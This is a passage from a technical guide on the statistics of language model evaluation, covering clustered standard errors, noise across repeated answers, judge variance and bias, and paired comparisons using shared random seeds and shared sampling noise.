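The corrections for multiple comparisons all assume that each standard error is correct. In language model evaluations, the standard error is often too small because scores that share a question, a reading passage or a judge tend to be too high or too low together.

### How much is a correlated score worth?

A cluster is a group of scores that share a cause of variation, such as five wordings of one question. Suppose a cluster contains m scores, each with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

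(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent scores would have a variance of σ²/m, so the correlation multiplies the variance by the term in brackets, called the design effect. An evaluation with n scores in independent clusters of m has the same design effect, so it carries as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent scores. This effective sample size is n when ρ is 0 and n/m, the number of clusters, when ρ is 1.

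*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for m when clusters differ in size. The correlation ρ is also the share of total variance that lies between clusters.

Even a modest correlation within clusters greatly reduces the effective sample size when the clusters are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

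*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9 between questions on the same rule. At 75% accuracy, correcting for this correlation widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5 points. Safety benchmarks may have a similar problem, because developers often generate their prompts from a modest number of templates (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026).

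Clustering doesn't always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that adjusting for clusters of votes on the same prompt barely changed standard errors on Chatbot Arena, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

### The clustered standard error

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which takes the correlation directly from the scores. Write s̄ for the average score and SE₀ for the ordinary standard error. Then

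SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. Each product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If questions in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

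For example, pasting Galleon's 5,000 results into the spreadsheet twice reduced its ordinary standard error from 0.67 points to 0.48. If we treat each result and its copy as a cluster, the products add as much variance as the ordinary formula gives. The total variance is then 2 × 0.475², so the standard error is 0.67 again.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics question translated into several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

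| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size is nearly three times as large. It has only about three questions per passage, compared with 16 for DROP. Scores on questions about the same passage are also less correlated, at roughly 0.1 compared with 0.5 if we assume that each dataset's questions are divided evenly among its passages.

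A mixed-effects model can also account for clustering by estimating a random effect for each cluster. Mandujano Reyes shows that this approach agrees with Miller's formula when all pairs of questions within clusters are equally correlated. In his simulations, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one. In his first attempt, with weakly clustered right-or-wrong data, the mixed model estimated the variance between clusters as zero, meaning no clustering, so he switched to Miller's formula.

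If a team tested differences with standard errors that were too small by a factor of 3.05, it would get false positives 52% of the time instead of 5%. With a factor of 1.88, the rate would be 30%.

These rates apply only if the differences between models are as strongly clustered as the scores, and the differences are often less clustered. When two models answer questions about the same passage, the passage's difficulty largely cancels in a paired test. *Who Gets Named* warns against applying its design effect to comparisons between models because all four models answered every prompt, which makes the comparisons more precise.

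Miller subtracts the two models' scores on each question, then applies the clustered formula to the differences. These differences still reflect any tendency for one model's lead to vary from cluster to cluster. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) likewise calculates ρ from paired differences.

*DiagnosticIQ* shows that the remaining correlation can affect p-values. For the top two models, a paired test that counted each rule once gave a p-value about three times as large as one that counted each question. The test by rule found no significant difference between the models in any of the four closest pairs of top models.

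Mandujano Reyes's mixed model gives each subject a single level of difficulty for all language models, so it can't represent a language model that is unusually good at law. If language models have such strengths, his standard errors are too small for claims about subjects beyond the 14 in the benchmark.

### Why ten answers are not ten questions

Several answers to one question also form a cluster. Let x be the average score a model would get on a question over unlimited attempts. The variance of a single score is then the variance of x between questions (data noise, in Wang's terms) plus the average variance of the answers to a given question (prediction noise). If the model answers each of n questions K times, its overall score has variance

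(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

More answers per question reduce only the prediction variance term, while more questions reduce both that term and the data variance term. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

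If an evaluator instead pooled ten answers per question as if they were independent, the standard error would be half what it should be. In this example ρ is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3, so the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4. Ten answers to one question give as much information as 2.5 answers to separate questions, and a thousand give less than three would.

The invented team has 1,000 marked answers per condition on each trait, from 200 prompts and five training runs. If two runs' answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. With 30% of answers sycophantic, the standard error is 2.3 points, between the 1.4 points for 1,000 independent answers and the 3.2 points for 200. This calculation still treats answers from the same training run as independent.

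Counting prompts and counting responses can also measure different things. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. For one of those four, only about half of the sampled responses were more harmful than a refusal. Readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users, from the count of prompts.

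Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, to remove prediction noise. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model's chances of answering them correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers correctly where its chance was above one half and always fails where it was below. The data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than for a single answer at the normal temperature, and sampling more answers can't reduce it. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, where data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total hardly changed.

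### How much does averaging help in practice?

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger, probably because the same questions are hard for models trained on similar data. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

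In his HumanEval example, where models score around 50%, averaging alone helps about as much as pairing alone, and using both helps far more.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers each | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

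The noise that remains after both comes from questions that favour one model over the other.

The gain can be larger for closely related models. Wang used the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the standard error to about 24% of its original size.

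Wang's measurements also provide a rule of thumb. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is, on many benchmarks, close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified, this gives 1.9 points, so a gap of less than about 3.8 points probably isn't significant.

To decide whether more answers per question would help, a team must estimate data noise and prediction noise separately. The variance of the question averages overstates data noise because, with K answers per question, it still includes 1/K of the prediction variance, which the team must subtract. This correction matters most in paired comparisons, where data noise is small. Using five answers per question on MATH500, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, and adding questions didn't reduce the error.

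Averaging can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines one model that is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and another that is right 61%. With enough answers, the difference becomes significant, but if each model gave the majority vote of its repeated answers, both would get nearly every question right.

### What rerunning the evaluation leaves out

Some researchers run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the total scores as their error bar. This includes prediction noise but leaves out data noise, because every run uses the same questions.

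Such an interval is appropriate for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, but too narrow for a claim about mathematics or sycophancy in general. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), several prominent benchmarks report such intervals. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also reported them, and acknowledged that they could be too narrow.

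One of Messing's examples is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The published intervals overstated how well the benchmark could rank the models, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied.

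The spread of total scores across a few runs is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions and compared this estimate with one based on the variation in answers within each question. The estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance, because it used five totals instead of 500 individual answers.

### One judge for every score

The invented team used a single judge model with a single set of instructions. If that judge is too strict, all 108,000 marks are too low, and adding prompts won't help. Suppose judges differ in strictness with variance J, and the team picks one at random. The variance of a condition's score is then

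σ²/n + J

With M judges the second term falls to J/M, but no increase in n affects it.

Messing's framework estimates such terms from a pilot study that varies the judge, the judge's instructions and other settings. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than his corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

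In the safety application, three judges scored 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but differences in how the judges reacted to it accounted for 12.4%. Using three judges and three sets of instructions would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

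On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which are scored with an answer key instead of a judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and only 2.7% from the prompt. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than adding prompts does.

More data can make a single judge's confidence intervals less reliable. Messing used three judges and five sets of instructions to mark 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the truth only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that combination's average instead of the average over all 15.

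Whether differences between judges count as error depends on the claim. The claim that one particular judge marked 30% of the answers as sycophantic doesn't need a wider interval, and Messing acknowledges that his intervals are too wide when the claim concerns a fixed panel of judges. But readers usually want to know how sycophantic the answers are, not just how one judge labeled them. The size of the correction is also uncertain, because three judges are too few to estimate reliably how much judges vary in general.

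In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found that judges had an even larger effect. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and judged all the answers, including their own. The variance between judges ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 depending on the model being judged, which is a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points. With one answer per question and one judge, this variance made up over 94% of the variance in a model's score.

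Their remedy is to shuffle the questions and assign the judges in rotation. Each judge marks an equal share, so the judges' average strictness cancels out at no extra cost. With five judgments per question, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. Rotation brings scores closer to the panel's, but it can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

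### When does judge error cancel?

Judge error can affect results even when a team only compares configurations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) fixed one judge at temperature zero and used paired tests so that "any residual judge noise cancels across configurations being compared", but only error that is the same for every configuration cancels. Random mistakes on individual answers still add noise to the difference between configurations. Using more prompts will average out that noise, but it won't remove a bias towards one configuration.

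In *CyclicJudge*, five judges gave Gemini 3 Flash average scores ranging from 8.02 to 9.88. Their differences in strictness almost entirely cancelled when four of them compared it with GPT-5.2, and all four put Gemini ahead by 0.11 to 0.19 points. The fifth judge, GPT-5.2 itself, showed bias by putting its own answers ahead by 0.47 points.

Cancellation can fail badly when the models differ more. Gemini's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from zero, with Qwen as the judge, to 2.7 points. The judges disagreed more about this difference than about either model's score, so the 94% figure can greatly overstate the error in a comparison of two similar models and understate it for two dissimilar ones.

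For a judge that marks each answer yes or no, a formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes the conditions for cancellation exact. Let θ be the true share of sycophantic answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of sycophantic answers it marks as sycophantic, and its specificity is the share of other answers it correctly clears. The share it marks as sycophantic is

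θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If both error rates are the same for two conditions, subtracting gives

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7, which makes real differences harder to detect. A true difference of zero still appears as zero on average, so the judge causes no extra false positives.

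Suppose the judge's specificity is 80% for the baseline and 75% for a variant. If 30% of the answers are sycophantic in both conditions, the judge will mark 41% of the baseline's answers and 44.5% of the variant's as sycophantic. With enough prompts, this false difference of 3.5 points will become highly significant.

Fiedler found that judges' error rates differed between answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro questions. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the same judge's marks showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

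Fine-tuning can easily change a feature of the answers that affects the judge's choices. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that cheap ones strongly preferred longer, more elaborate answers, while frontier models didn't. If a dataset makes answers longer and a judge rates longer answers higher, the judge's choices alone can't show whether the answers also improved. If the invented team's baseline gives unusually short answers, all eight comparisons could be biased in the same direction.

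Evaluators can correct for such errors by having people label a sample of answers, estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and solving the formula for θ. The correction can fail if they estimate sensitivity and specificity for one condition and reuse them for the rest. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where the judge was much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, this shared correction was worse than no correction. On the real biology questions, it gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

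Each condition therefore needs its own labelled answers, at least until the team has shown that the judge's error rates are stable. Collecting 100 labels for each of twelve traits in each of nine conditions would require 10,800 labels. If the team had named sycophancy in advance as the main trait, labelling it alone would require 900.

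## What do two conditions share when they share a random seed?

The invented team used the same five training seeds for all nine conditions. If two runs with the same seed tend to score above or below their conditions' averages together, subtracting one score from the other cancels some of that shared variation, as pairing by question does. Whether they do depends on what the seed controls.

A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, a program that computes a list of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same list. Sharing a seed makes two conditions' scores correlated only if their software uses those numbers for the same purposes and the same numbers tend to raise or lower both scores.

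### What a training seed fixes

When a team fine-tunes a model, random numbers usually determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. If the team uses dropout, they also determine which parts of the network are switched off at each training step.

Many teams add new weights through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices beside each layer. One matrix starts at random values and the other at zero. The model therefore starts with the same behavior whatever the seed, but the random values influence the direction in which training changes it.

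*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Runs with the same seed had the same data order and the same starting values for a new output layer, but only LoRA had the random matrices. The team used a separate random number generator for the data order. With a single generator, LoRA's extra weights would have drawn more random numbers and changed that order.

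A seed may also control less than researchers expect. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), three training runs with different seeds all processed the data in the same order because the software never passed the seed to the code that shuffles the examples.

To compare these sources of variation, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models for each of three settings. The models' loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) also found that such contributions aren't additive. In its experiments, which used 200 seeds for each source of variation,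 starting weights and data order had effects of similar size.

This matters because conditions often share one source but not the other. On the figures above, two otherwise identical runs with the same starting weights but different data orders would have a correlation of about 1 − (0.0072/0.0082)² = 0.23. Two with only the data order in common would have a correlation of about 0.14. (Both figures are rough, with five models per setting.)

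The invented team's conditions use different datasets, so if the seed puts example 417 first, that example might be a flattering book review in one condition and a neutral paragraph in another. The conditions share their starting values and perhaps their dropout, but the shared order means little unless the datasets match example by example.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten pretraining seeds, trained all 90 new combinations, then fine-tuned each model and measured how well it generalised. A seed's original score correlated at −0.12 with the average score of its starting weights under other data orders, and at 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other starting weights. A good seed seems to have been a lucky combination of the two rather than a set of starting weights that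 would help under any data order, though ten seeds are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### How two models draw the same token

A sampling seed fixes the randomness in a model's answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random. In the Gumbel-max method, the software draws a random number g for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the token with the largest value of

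log(probability) + g

This method selects each token with exactly the right probability. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a machine learning library, works this way.

Suppose a user shares a poem, and three models each choose the first word of a reply. All three receive the same noise: 0.2 for "Great", 1.1 for "Good" and −0.3 for "Honestly". Each cell shows the word's probability, then its total with the noise added.

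| Model | "Great" | "Good" | "Honestly" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, −0.49 | 30%, −0.10 | 20%, −1.91 | "Good" |
| B | 45%, −0.60 | 30%, −0.10 | 25%, −1.69 | "Good" |
| C | 80%, −0.02 | 10%, −1.20 | 10%, −2.60 | "Great" |

In this draw, the noise favours "Good" enough that A and B both output it, although "Great" was more likely for each. C still outputs "Great" because that word is likely enough under C to outweigh the noise. Over many draws, A and B would output the same word 94% of the time with shared noise, compared with 37% with separate noise. For A and C, the figures are 70% and 45%.

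Similar models can therefore produce identical text for a while. But even if they agreed on 94% of tokens, only 29% of their answers would still match after 20 tokens. After the first difference, the models are continuing different texts, so their probabilities change. They may then use the same noise for the 30th token when one is in the middle of a compliment and the other is starting a new sentence.

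### How much sampling does shared noise save?

Suppose model A answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and model B 70% of the time. With shared noise, B is right whenever A is, so their scores differ in only 10% of draws. The variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. With separate noise it is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, so an evaluator would need five times as many answers to estimate the difference equally well. (In a case this simple, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluator could read the probabilities directly and skip the sampling.)

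Sharing noise doesn't change either model's average score. It reduces the variance of the difference between the two scores by twice their covariance, so it helps whenever the models tend to be right or wrong together. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing noise helps for questions with two possible answers, and for other one-token answers if the models are similar enough.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose a question has one correct token, and the two models give it probabilities p and q. With shared noise, the Gumbel-max method makes both models answer correctly with probability at least pq/(p + q − pq). This is never lower than pq, the probability with separate noise, so sharing noise can't make the comparison less precise on such questions, however different the models are.

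Longer answers have no such guarantee. *Cord* (2026) proves that sharing noise never increases the variance, but only for settings of one model drawn at random from the same distribution. With two fixed models, noise that helps one could harm the other. If both models always choose their most likely token, there is no noise to share.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on MMLU's college computer science questions. They needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 points when the models shared noise. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models. They report similar results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, where answers are longer, but the correlation was essentially zero for very different models.

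The invented team's nine conditions should suit this method, since they are variants of one model and use the same tokens. But sharing noise reduces only prediction noise, so it helps little if the team has already averaged many answers to each prompt.

### Why can shared noise change a ranking?

In some evaluations, a person or a judge model picks the better of two answers, and models are ranked by how often they win. Shared noise can change this ranking even with unlimited data. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each answer is either good or bad and two equally good answers count as a tie. The last row of the table adds a measure they don't use.

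| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good answer, first prompt | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Chance of a good answer, second prompt | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average win rate, separate noise | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Average win rate, shared noise | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Win rate minus loss rate, either method | +0.75 points | −0.75 points | 0 |

Model 3 ranks first with separate noise, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise. On the first prompt, every model gives a good answer about half the time, so with separate noise model 3 often wins because it happened to draw its good answer when its rival drew a bad one. Shared noise turns most of those wins into ties. More data won't make the two rankings agree, because the two win rates measure different quantities.

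The conflict in this example comes from counting ties as losses. Ranking the models by wins minus losses gives the same order under both methods, and that order matches the order of their average chances of a good answer (70%, 69% and 69.5%). This works whenever answers are graded only as good or bad. With finer grades of quality, even wins minus losses can depend on how the evaluator pairs the answers.

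The evidence that sharing noise changes real rankings is weaker. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers of six Llama models to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena. Shared and separate noise gave the same order, except that an 8-billion-parameter model ranked first alone under shared noise but tied for first with a compressed copy of itself under separate noise. They give each win rate an interval of about ±0.2 points, which probably leaves out the uncertainty from sampling questions. An interval that narrow could include it only if a model's win rate had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the 500 questions, which is implausibly small.

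Separate noise is sometimes the better choice. A user who receives one answer from each model sees answers with separate noise, so the ordinary win rate correctly measures how often that user would prefer each model. This doesn't affect the invented team, because it compares average trait scores, which sharing noise doesn't change.

### Do shared training seeds produce similar scores?

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that evaluators usually report. Cancelling even part of that variation would be valuable.

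The strongest evidence that shared seeds can do this comes from research outside language models. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The two sets of results had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome measured and the government's objective.

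If two conditions vary equally across seeds and have a correlation of ρ, pairing them by seed multiplies the standard error of their difference by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.68 reduces the standard error by 43%, and one of 0.99 reduces it by 90%. In one comparison, a basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval ran from −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero.

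Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few broad fiscal policies, and that the seed largely determines which one, with or without the basic income. The seed also fixes the simulated economy's starting conditions and later random events. In fine-tuning, the seed controls much less. Every run starts from the same base model regardless of seed, so the common start doesn't make runs with the same seed more alike than runs with different seeds.

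Alderete and colleagues fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter language model to recognise unsafe prompts, using the same 15 seeds for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The correlation between the two methods' scores was −0.36, so pairing by seed made the interval for the difference wider. With 15 seeds, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.19, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

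Pairing couldn't have helped much in that comparison anyway. LoRA's scores had a standard deviation of 1.99 points across seeds, compared with 0.39 for full fine-tuning. Even a perfect correlation between the two methods' scores would have reduced the variance of the difference by only 38%, because full fine-tuning's scores varied too little to cancel most of the variation in LoRA's.

The choice of seed can also change the measured effect. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on training sets of different sizes. With seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples reduced the error rate by 1.4 points. With three other seeds, the changes were −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points. With seed 42 alone, more data appeared to improve the model steadily, but the averages over the other three seeds were almost flat.

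The part of a seed's effect that differs between conditions is called the seed-by-condition interaction. Subtracting two scores that share a seed removes the part of the effect that is the same in both conditions, but not the interaction. Relying on a single shared seed is therefore risky, because a difference found with seed 42 might not hold for other seeds.

It is unclear how far this applies to behavioural traits. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, describes the effect of training randomness on such measures as largely unexplored. The invented team can't settle the question with its own data either, because with only five seeds, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two conditions would have a 95% interval from about −0.68 to +0.96.

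### When one seed serves every prompt

Sharing sampling noise between prompts can be harmful, even though sharing it between conditions can be useful. If the software restarts its random number generator with the same seed for each prompt, every answer begins with the same noise. In the poem example, a draw that favours "Good" would favour it in the replies to all 200 prompts.

As an extreme case, suppose a model gives one-word answers to 200 prompts, with a 30% chance of a sycophantic "yes" on each. If the same random draw decides every answer, the model says "yes" to all 200 or to none. The true standard error is then √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 percentage points, instead of the 3.2 points expected with independent draws. The usual formula would give zero, because all the answers are the same. The effect is normally weaker, because real prompts have different probabilities and longer answers soon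 diverge.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, asked three video generators for clips with particular physical properties, such as a given strength of gravity. In clips with measurable motion, two of the three produced one of a few wrong values, which depended on the sampling seed and not on the requested value. An evaluator who used one seed for every request would mistake that seed's value for the generator's usual behaviour. Language models may be much less sensitive to the seed.

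A similar mistake is to ask for ten answers to a prompt with the same seed each time, because the software may return ten copies of one answer. Averaging them removes no prediction noise, and the model looks perfectly consistent.

Looking for duplicates is a sensible but inconclusive check. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small coding models, an automatic check for reused results found 28 prompt-output pairs that had already appeared in an earlier stage. The researchers found that different seeds had produced the matching outputs.

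### When the same seed gives different noise

Two runs with the same seed may still draw different noise or produce different answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the hardware or the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) can alter that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer changes with it. If the software draws noise for a whole batch at once, a prompt's noise may also depend on its place in the batch.

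Evaluators have little control over what a seed fixes when a model runs on another company's servers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used hosted judge models that accepted a seed. Repeated calls with the same prompt still returned different text, even at a temperature of zero, although the judge's verdict stayed the same in all four tests. The paper published the judges' full answers so that others could check the results without relying on seeds.

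Alderete and colleagues warn that training, too, may not produce the same model when their code is rerun with the same seed. Their software has a mode that makes training exactly repeatable, but even with the same seed, training in that mode differs from training in the default mode from the first steps. To keep hardware differences out of their comparisons, they ran both conditions with a given seed on the same machine.

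### Accidental reuse

Large studies often calculate seeds with a formula, which can give the same seed to analyses that should be separate. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) audited the seeds in their own study of image classifiers, *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. One formula for their control analyses added 7 × (view number) + (repeat number) to a base value. A view was one way of representing a model's output. View 0 on repeat 7 therefore had the same seed as view 1 on repeat 0. In one benchmark, between two and four analyses shared each of 558 seeds, so they used identical random shuffles and noise.

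The audit also found that two of their benchmarks had used the same random shuffles throughout. The second benchmark could still be compared with the first, but it wasn't an independent confirmation. Elsewhere in the study, 6,400 pairs of analyses had matching seeds but different data, so their shuffles differed. Liang and colleagues did not rerun anything, but they reported only one of the two benchmarks' counts and warned readers not to treat the pooled counts as independent evidence.

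For future work, they recommend a seed tree, which derives a separate stream of random numbers for each purpose from one starting number. The invented team could derive each sampling seed from the training run, trait, prompt and repeat number, but not from the condition. All nine conditions would then receive the same noise for the same prompt, while different prompts and repeated answers would receive different noise.

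## Which tests are valid when conditions share seeds?

The invented team's nine conditions all used the same five training seeds, so each run of a variant can be paired with the baseline run that used the same seed. Ignoring this pairing can hide real effects, while counting every prompt as a separate experiment can produce false positives more than half the time.

### What cancels and what remains

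For one trait, each run's score is a sum of four parts:

score = condition average + seed effect + seed-by-condition interaction + noise

The condition average is the condition's mean score over all possible seeds. The seed effect raises or lowers every condition's score by the same amount, and the interaction is the part of a seed's effect that differs between conditions. The noise comes from randomness in the answers and in the judge's marks.

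Now subtract the baseline's score from a variant's score with the same seed. Both contain the same seed effect, so it cancels, but the two interactions and the two noise terms remain. Write A, G and E for the variances of the seed effect, the interaction and the noise, and suppose that all these terms are independent. Over S shared seeds, the average difference has variance

2(G + E)/S

If each condition had its own seeds, nothing would cancel and the variance would be

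2(A + G + E)/S

Suppose the seed effect has a standard deviation of 4 points, the interaction 2 points and the noise 2.5 points. With five seeds, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points with separate seeds and 2.0 with shared seeds. More answers per prompt would reduce the noise, but even with no noise, the interaction would leave a standard error of 1.3 points with shared seeds, which only more seeds can reduce. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for image classifiers, that a larger test set reduces the noise in each run's score but not the variation between runs.

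In this model, the scores of two conditions run with the same seed have a correlation of A/(A + G + E), which is 0.61 in the example and can't be negative. In reality, a seed might help one condition and harm another. The interactions would then be negatively correlated, and if this outweighed the shared effect, pairing would increase the variance.

### Which way do the wrong tests err?

An unpaired test estimates the standard error from the spread of each condition's five scores. That spread includes the seed effect, which cancels in the difference between conditions, so the estimate is too large. If the two conditions have equal variance and a correlation of r, the true standard error is √(1 − r) times the test's estimate. With r = 0.5 the factor is 0.707, so a difference must exceed 1.96/0.707 = 2.77 true standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Chance alone produces a difference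 that large only 0.6% of the time.

This lower false positive rate comes with lower power. A true difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time would be significant in the unpaired test only about 51% of the time. If r is −0.5 instead, the true standard error is 1.22 times the one the unpaired test uses, and the false positive rate is 11%.

| Analysis at the 5% level | Correlation | False positives |
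|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test on seed averages | 0.5 between conditions | 0.6% |
| Unpaired test on seed averages | −0.5 between conditions | 11% |
| 1,000 differences treated as independent | 0.01 within a seed | 26% |
| 1,000 differences treated as independent | 0.05 within a seed | 55% |

(These are large-sample figures, and the last two rows ignore clustering by prompt.)

The last two rows describe a team that takes the difference between the two conditions' scores on each prompt under each seed, then treats all 1,000 differences (5 seeds × 200 prompts) as independent. Differences from the same pair of runs are correlated because they share that pair's interaction. If the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the standard error is too small by a factor of about 3.3.

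Even a correlation of 0.05 implies a lot of variation between seeds. If the single-prompt differences have a variance of 0.3, the true difference between conditions varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 12 points. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 5 points, but the test still gives false positives 26% of the time.

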